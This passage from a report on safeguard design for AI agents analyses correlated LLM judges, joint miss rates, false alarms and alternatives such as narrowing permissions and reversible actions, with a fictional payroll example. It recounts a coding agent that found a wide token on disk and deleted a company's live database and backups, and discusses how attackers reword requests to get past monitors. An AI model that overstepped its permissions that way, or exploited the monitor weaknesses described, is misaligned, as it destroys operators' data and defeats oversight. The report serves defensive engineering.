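Halving the correlation between judges, φ, would make the nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes, more than adding any number of judges could achieve at the old correlation. But using judges from different companies did not halve it. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's value fell to 1.9 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step also increased the correlation.

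The panel decided by majority vote and was seldom better than its best member. The last row of the table comes from a separate test in which the judges chose the better of two answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

An operator without labelled cases could not have known which judge was best. The comparison also does not mean that a stack should have only one judge. Weaker judges can outvote a better one in a majority vote, but not in a stack, where any judge can stop an action alone. Adding a judge to a stack therefore never raises the joint miss rate, provided the judges do not affect each other, but it does add false alarms.

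*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement on the same three datasets with 32 mostly newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, which is consistent with Kohli's result. These figures imply an average φ of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in Kohli's panel. The two panels differ in more than age, but newer models have evidently not solved the problem. Because both studies used the same tasks, their agreement is weaker evidence about other kinds of judgement. On a fourth dataset, of potentially toxic online comments, a different panel of 32 was worth 1.7 effective votes.

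Li and colleagues also estimated how many randomly chosen people the panel was worth. Their estimate was 2.3 to 3.8 when they measured how accurately the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 when they measured how varied its errors were. A claim that a panel is "worth six judges" therefore means little unless it specifies what was measured.

Choosing the panel's judges mattered more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The panel's errors became 25% to 56% more varied, and its accuracy rose slightly. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. This result fits with Yang's crude pattern list, which added protection even though it missed most actions. But Li and colleagues tested the new panels on the same items they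 had used to choose them, so an operator who copies the method should hold back some cases for the final comparison.

### Why effective votes do not give the joint miss rate

Li and colleagues warn that their figures do not put a limit on how often a majority vote is wrong. The figures also do not give the chance that every judge is wrong at once. On Kohli's main dataset, the judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average. At that error rate, 2.18 independent judges would all be wrong on about 8.6% of items, and nine would all be wrong on less than one item in 1,000. The nine actual judges were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, or 5.1%.

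The error can also be much larger in the other direction. In the earlier example of five checks on one server that is down 1% of the time, φ is only 0.08, which gives 3.8 effective votes. That many independent checks would together miss about 0.02% of dangerous actions, but the real figure is 1%. The two figures differ because effective votes measure how much the average of several verdicts varies, while the joint miss rate depends only on the rare cases in which every verdict is wrong.

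A unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems when judges' errors are correlated. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. An operator who lets an agent act without human review whenever every judge approves is relying on the 0.02% figure.

### Five criteria for a safeguard that is really different

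The fact that a safeguard comes from a different supplier is weak evidence that it will help. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between probes of one type from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly. About half of the shared errors came from the probes' individual error rates, which a change of family does not improve. Shared error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator learns far more from measuring a pair's shared errors than from knowing which suppliers made the models.

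The NRC looks at how systems are built and run, and its reviewers apply five criteria when a nuclear applicant relies on diversity to rule out a common-cause failure. The refund agent's operator might want to add a check that looks up each order in the payment records before approving a refund.

| NRC criterion | What the operator would have to show |
|---|---|
| Each diverse part can perform the whole safety function alone, and the design allows for unwanted activation | The lookup can stop every kind of dangerous refund without the judge, and a false alarm does not leave a payment half finished |
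| The parts do not depend on common components and are not vulnerable to the same common-cause failures | The lookup reads the payment records directly, not the agent's summary of them |
| They share no resources, or engineering or maintenance tools, whose failure could disable them together | The lookup has its own server and login, and a faulty update tool cannot break both checks |
| Each part is reliable and available when the plant needs it | The lookup still answers during a sale, when refunds and database traffic both peak |
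| Regular checks confirm that each part still works | A daily test refund that the lookup must block |

The third criterion is easy to overlook when assessing tools. Two checks may run different software on different servers, but if one deployment script updates both, a mistake in the script can disable both at once.

Most AI stacks could not meet the first criterion. A filter that recognises destructive commands and a judge that recognises misleading scripts may complement each other well, with a φ near or below zero, but the pair would fail the criterion because neither can do the whole job alone. The NRC's standard suits systems that each perform a complete function, such as shutting down a reactor. An AI operator who cannot meet it may still benefit from a second check, but has to measure the joint miss rate and cannot assume that one check will catch what the other misses.

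An applicant that relies on exhaustive testing instead faces a huge task. A controller with 20 on-off switches has about a million combinations of inputs, and about a trillion sequences of two combinations. The applicant must also test every change between operating modes, compare all outputs with answers fixed in advance, and run the tests on a system that accurately represents the one it will install. An action of 100 typed characters could take about 10¹⁹⁸ forms. Testing a judge that reads such text can estimate its miss rate but cannot show that no shared defect remains.

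The NRC will also consider other methods, such as a watchdog timer that works independently of the main software and can put equipment into a safe state. For an AI agent, a separate timer could suspend its login whenever the checks stop reporting. This would deal with checks that crash, but not with checks that keep running but give wrong results.

### What another safeguard costs

If any layer can block an action, false alarms add up. For independent layers with false-alarm rates f₁, f₂ and so on,

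false-alarm rate of the stack = 1 − (1−f₁)(1−f₂)…

Patil used this formula to estimate a rate of 7.8% for seven layers around a government chatbot, and called that unacceptable for a public service. Patil proposes responding to a single alarm with more scrutiny instead of a refusal, which lowers the estimate to about 2.6%. An attack that only one layer recognised would be treated the same way, so the operator has to measure the joint miss rate again after this change. The formula can also be too optimistic, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that safeguards that alter a model's input or output can together cause refusals that none causes alone.

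The loss from blocked work can exceed the harm avoided. A new check with a false-alarm rate of 1% would stop about 990 of the website agent's harmless edits each year. At three minutes each, releasing them would take a person about 50 hours. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured this loss for agents that act in a physical setting. One agent completed 62% of its safe tasks without a guardrail, 59% with a guardrail that had a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and 45% with one that had a rate of 27%. Giving the second guardrail an image of what the agent could see cut its false-alarm rate to 18%, but also made the warning signs of an attack less prominent. Nearly all the guardrails also slowed the agent down.

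Diversity also adds complexity. *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010), a report by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) for engineers at nuclear plants, argues that this is unavoidable and that diversity does little against mistakes in the requirements. EPRI thinks defensive design, which means designing software so that whole classes of defects cannot occur or be triggered, may often protect more. It also usually adds no complexity. EPRI works for utilities, which have to pay for diverse systems, so it has a reason to favour the cheaper option, but the argument is sound for cases like the long script with one destructive line. The operator could add another judge to look for such lines, or require the agent to submit one command at a time so that there is no long script to hide them in.

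A new safeguard needs its own connections, and failures can spread through them. The NRC warns that linking functions that used to run on separate equipment can introduce new ways to fail. The refund lookup, for example, needs access to the payment records. If its login can also change them, an attacker who takes over the lookup can alter the records. If the lookup slows down under heavy traffic and the agent treats no answer as approval, refunds can go through unchecked.

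Finally, the different safeguard may be weak. Suppose the operator replaces the judge with a check whose misses are independent of the filter's. The joint miss rate falls only if the new check's miss rate is lower than the judge's miss rate on actions the filter missed, which is 55% for the example pair at φ = 0.5. A check that misses 60% of dangerous actions would raise the joint miss rate from 5.5% to 6%, despite removing the correlation. Keeping the judge and adding the check would avoid this increase but would cause more false alarms.

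The quickest way to test a new safeguard is to run it on known cases that the operator's existing safeguards all missed. If it stops only three of 30, it probably shares their weakness, even if it does well on the supplier's own test. After installation, a drop in alarms from the reviewers' queue can also be misleading, because reviewers who approve every referral within seconds are no longer acting as a safeguard. If staff keep asking for more exemptions, the exemptions will soon make a safeguard ineffective.

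### Removing a shared component

Redesign changes the system around the safeguards, for example by removing a component on which several of them depend. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare did this after two global outages in November and December 2025. It secures its internal systems with its own products, so a failure of its network could also cut engineers off from the tools they needed to repair it. Emergency access was limited to a handful of people and a few tools. Cloudflare built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026.

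Removing a shared dependency is better than adding another safeguard when the shared component sets the lowest joint miss rate that the stack can reach, as the server did in the example with five checks. However, the dependency can return. A year later, someone may connect the backup route to the main login system to save work, and nobody will notice until both fail. Cloudflare has written its lessons into mandatory engineering rules, and AI reviewers check all its code against them. These reviews help with mistakes that are visible in the code, but only a drill shows whether the backup works when the main system is down. If a drill fails, or if nobody has held one since the last big change, the operator should assume that the component is shared again.

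### Narrowing what the system may do

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company had created the access token the agent used for managing web domains, but the token also allowed data to be deleted. Abdelwahab, writing for the company's cloud provider, Railway, reports that the agent found the token on disk and sent the deletion command directly to Railway's API.

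A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent intended and however it worded the command. When an agent does not need a dangerous ability, narrowing its permissions is better than adding another safeguard, because the agent can no longer take a dangerous action that the checks might miss. Narrowing permissions helps less when useful and dangerous actions need the same permission. The refund agent must be able to pay refunds, for example, though the operator could cap each one at $100.

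*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes a theoretical case for such limits. In its mathematical model, detection cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. Removing a dangerous ability also keeps working as attackers improve, while a detector needs constant improvement. The result depends on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, and the model's numbers are only illustrative. A filter that checks actions before they run can intercept some of them, so the argument does not justify removing it. The argument applies to actions that every check approves, like the deletion of "temp2".

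Narrowing an agent's permissions fails when the agent finds a wider permission elsewhere, as happened at PocketOS, or when staff widen the old one to finish an urgent job. Both failures will be visible in the access logs. Any deletion by an account that should not be able to delete means the limit is not working, even if the deletion did no harm.

### Making the harm reversible

The command that deleted PocketOS's data also erased the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. Railway eventually recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported.

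Anyone who deleted data through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. There had been a warning about this in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum. A customer asked for help after losing data on 13 April, and an employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions through the website. According to Abdelwahab, Railway has since extended the window to deletions through the programming interface.

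When dangerous actions look like useful ones, any check would either miss many dangerous actions or block too much work, so making harm reversible is better than adding another check. Reversal works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. The estimate of $5,500 a year for the hospital agent with backups assumes that staff always notice a mistake before the backup expires. If they notice 95% of mistakes in time, the expected harm is about $33,000 a year, which is over the $20,000 limit. They would have to notice at least 97.3% to meet the limit. For a rarely opened patient record, 48 hours would be far too short a time to notice a mistake.

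A company can cancel a leaked password, but it cannot reverse the disclosure of a patient's file once someone has read it. For irreversible harms like this, the operator has to prevent the action or limit what the agent can read.

A successful test restore is the only good evidence that a backup works. The operator should run that test for every route by which the agent could delete data, and keep at least one copy that the agent's login cannot reach. A complaint about a loss that the safety window should have prevented, like the one of 13 April, is a sign that some route bypasses the window.

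### Withholding the system

If no redesign is ready, the operator can keep the system out of use. The hospital agent's expected harm of $550,000 a year is about $46,000 a month. Unless its work is worth more than that, the hospital is better off without it until the backups are in place. Even if the work is worth more, the loss would exceed the limit, and patients would bear much of it. While the agent is out of use, it can work on a copy of the records, where the operator can collect demands and test the restore procedure without risk to anyone.

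Withholding a model is also the best response when the fault is in the model and not in the checks around it, as with the OpenAI model that failed the company's alignment tests.

Withdrawing the system means losing the work it did, which creates pressure to bring it back too soon. On the day of the withdrawal, the operator should therefore write down the conditions for its return, such as a successful restore test and 300 planted demands without a joint miss. The withdrawal may also be incomplete, because staff who found the agent useful may keep using it through an old login or a personal account, with fewer safeguards than before. The operator can detect this from calls made by those accounts after the shutdown date, so it should cancel the agent's logins and keep watching for attempts to use them.

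## One system taken through the whole procedure

Suppose a payroll company uses an AI agent for four jobs: approving expense claims, changing employees' bank details, sending out clients' payrolls, and exporting staff records to outside firms. Two model judges check every action the agent proposes. The company could replace one of the judges with a rule filter for $60,000 a year per job.

The joint miss rates come from Yang's measurements. The two judges together missed 5.2% of dangerous actions (29 of 560), with a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 7.4%. The filter and one of those judges together missed 1.25% (7 of 560), with an interval of about 0.5% to 2.6%. All other figures about the company are fictional, and the example assumes that these rates hold for all four jobs.

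### Four jobs and four responses

Mistakes with expenses, bank details and payrolls cost money, so the company compares what the filter would save with what it costs. Under the four-step rule, it accepts the risk if the whole range of possible savings is below $60,000, monitors if the range includes $60,000 and waiting costs little, and diversifies if the whole range is above $60,000. Nobody can undo a leak of staff records, so for exports the managers have set a fixed limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak per year.

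| Job | Dangerous proposals per year | Harm per failure | Expected yearly harm, two judges | Expected yearly harm, filter and judge | Yearly saving (range) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense claims | 2,000 | $100 | $10,400 | $2,500 | $7,900 ($1,900 to $13,700) | Accept |
| Bank details | 200 | $5,000 | $51,800 | $12,500 | $39,300 ($9,400 to $68,500) | Monitor |
| Payrolls | 50 | $200,000 | $518,000 | $125,000 | $393,000 ($94,000 to $685,000) | Diversify |
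| Record exports | 0.5 | Irreversible | 0.026 leaks | 0.006 leaks | No price | Redesign |

The new stack lowers the joint miss rate by 22 in 560, or 3.9 percentage points, and the saving is that drop multiplied by the exposure. To get the range, the company subtracts opposite ends of the two intervals. The lowest saving assumes that the judges miss 3.5% and the new pair misses 2.6%. The highest assumes 7.4% and 0.5%. (The table uses unrounded figures.)

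For expense claims, even the highest saving is less than a quarter of the filter's price, so the company keeps the two judges.

For bank details, the best estimate of the saving is below the price of the filter, but the top of the range is above it. Even if the true saving were $68,500, waiting a year would cost only $8,500 after subtracting that price. More evidence is therefore worth little, so the company should not pay for a large test. It can count joint misses as they come to light, since an employee whose salary goes to the wrong account will usually complain soon after payday.

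At the measured rates, the filter would pay for itself if the agent made more than 305 dangerous proposals a year. With 200 proposals, it would pay for itself only if the judges jointly missed more than about 7.25% of them. The company could therefore plan to buy the filter if it finds 15 or more joint misses in a year, and otherwise accept the risk. If the true joint miss rate is 5.2%, this plan has about a 10% chance of leading to an unnecessary purchase.

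Under the $20,000 limit from the earlier examples, the company would have to diversify for bank details instead, because the two judges leave an expected harm of $51,800 a year.

For payrolls, the lowest saving is well above the price, so the company buys the filter. False alarms need not add much to the price. *AgentTrust* (2026), an earlier report by Yang on the same filter, added a judge that could overrule the filter only when its confidence was high. On the 630 actions that the filter's developers wrote, the judge cut the miss rate from 6.1% to 0.9% and left the false-alarm rate at 2.1%.

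For exports, the filter and judge would still allow about 0.006 leaks a year, roughly 60 times the limit. If the agent makes one dangerous proposal every two years, a stack of defences can miss no more than one in 5,000 to meet the limit. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need about 15,000 dangerous test actions without a joint miss. The company therefore removes the agent's permission to export records and gives the job to a member of staff with a separate login. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from the UK nuclear regulator ONR, uses the same order of preference, with avoiding the hazard first and mitigating the consequences last.

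### Why subtracting the intervals is cautious

Yang ran both stacks on the same 560 actions, and the stacks share a judge, but the ranges in the table treat the two joint miss rates as if they came from separate test sets. If the test set happened to contain unusually many hard actions, both rates would be too high, and part of the error would cancel out in the difference between them.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two systems case by case for this reason. Here, an action scores 1 if only the two judges miss it, −1 if only the filter and judge miss it, and 0 otherwise. The average score, d, is the drop in the joint miss rate. If a actions score 1 and b actions score −1 out of n, then

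standard error of d = √( ((a + b)/n − d²) / n )

Yang's counts imply that both stacks missed the same 4 to 7 actions. If the number is 4, then a is 25, b is 3 and the standard error is 0.93 percentage points. The 95% interval for the drop is then 2.1 to 5.8 points, or slightly narrower if the number is 7. The lowest saving on payrolls rises from $94,000 to about $211,000. The saving on bank details is between about $21,000 and $58,000. Even the higher figure is just below the filter's price, so on this calculation the company could accept the bank details risk immediately.

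This narrower range may be too optimistic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error here were 40% too small, the corrected range would be 0.9 to 7.0 points, almost the same as the range from subtracting the intervals. If it were 60% too small, the range would extend below zero, and even the payroll decision would be uncertain. The company has good reason to use the wider range, but the choice between accepting and monitoring the bank-details risk is close.

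Running each judge several times on every action and averaging the results should give the company a more precise estimate without labelling new actions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Adding reworded copies of the same actions would help much less, because the copies are not independent cases. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the dependence between those questions tripled the standard error.

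### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how each decision changes if one assumption is wrong.

| Changed assumption | Expense claims | Bank details | Payrolls | Record exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Monitor | Diversify | Redesign |
| The filter misses half of the dangerous actions | Accept | Accept | Diversify, but keep both judges | Redesign |
| The actions that the filter newly stops do four times the average harm | Accept | Diversify | Diversify | Redesign |
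| An attacker adapts to the checks | Accept, with a cap on claims | Redesign | Redesign | Redesign |
| Nobody reads the actions that a check refers for review | Accept | Monitor | Diversify | Redesign |

**The filter misses half of the dangerous actions.** This is realistic if nobody has written rules for payroll. *AgentTrust* reports that the filter classified only 48.1% of all actions in Yang's held-out collection correctly, compared with about 84% to 85% for four judges. If the filter misses half of the dangerous payroll actions, independently of the remaining judge, the new pair misses half of 10.5%, or about 5.3%. The two judges already miss only 5.2%, so the company would spend $60,000 and gain nothing. The stacks also tied in the held-out collection, where each missed one of 87 dangerous actions under strict scoring.

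The company should then add the filter to the payroll checks and keep both judges. If the filter's misses are independent, adding it halves the joint miss rate and saves about $259,000 a year. The same step would save only about $26,000 on bank details, so the company accepts the risk there.

Before replacing one judge with the filter, the company can test the filter on dangerous payroll actions that the other judge missed. The replacement is worthwhile only if the filter stops at least 57% of them. In Yang's full test set, the filter stopped 52 of 59.

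**Harm falls mostly on hard cases.** The saving comes from actions that both judges miss but the filter stops. These actions may be more harmful than average if the people behind the worst fraud take the most care over their wording. Careful wording can mislead judges. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* reports that in one setting, judges' confident errors rose from 1.5% to 7.9% on elaborately written wrong answers.

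If these actions do four times the average harm, the best estimate of the saving on bank details rises to $157,000. The range still includes the filter's price of $60,000, but a year's delay would cost about $97,000, so the company should buy the filter. The saving on expense claims would be at most $55,000, which is still below the price.

Alternatively, most of the harm may come from the few actions that also get past the filter. If the actions that the filter newly stops do only a quarter of the average harm, the saving on payrolls falls to $98,000. The filter would probably still be worth buying, but it would not reduce the worst losses. Holding each payroll for a day, so that staff can cancel it, would reduce them.

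**An attacker adapts to the checks.** The measured rates do not apply to a thief who keeps rewording requests. ONR does not use its numerical risk framework for security decisions, because an intelligent adversary acts deliberately. ONR instead considers current threats, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, and how bad the consequences could be.

Payrolls and bank details are obvious targets. Once a thief finds a wording that passes both checks, each fraudulent payroll costs $200,000, whichever stack the company uses. The filter still helps against ordinary mistakes, but the company also needs a person to approve any payroll that pays a new account. When an employee's bank details change, the company could wait a few days before using the new account and notify the employee through the old contact details.

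The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other cyber security agencies co-wrote, also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions. For moderate stakes, it suggests approval by several agents. That would be weak protection if the agents resemble Yang's judges, which often miss the same actions. Its general advice is stricter, and says organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Of the company's four jobs, only expense claims might qualify.

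Even there, a thief could submit the same kind of $100 claim repeatedly, and 600 successful claims would cost as much as the filter. The company can still accept the risk if it caps how many claims the agent may approve for each employee. For exports, removing the permission still works, as long as the agent cannot access another login that allows them.

**If nobody reads the actions that a check refers for review,** the two judges' joint misses rise from 29 to 35, a miss rate of 6.25%, while the filter and judge still miss 7. The best estimate of the saving becomes $10,000 for expense claims, $50,000 for bank details and $500,000 for payrolls, but no decision changes. The case for monitoring bank details becomes stronger, because even the narrower range from Miller's method, about $30,000 to $70,000, now includes the filter's price. The company can prevent these extra misses by holding every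 referred action until a person has dealt with it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends making this the default when an agent is uncertain.
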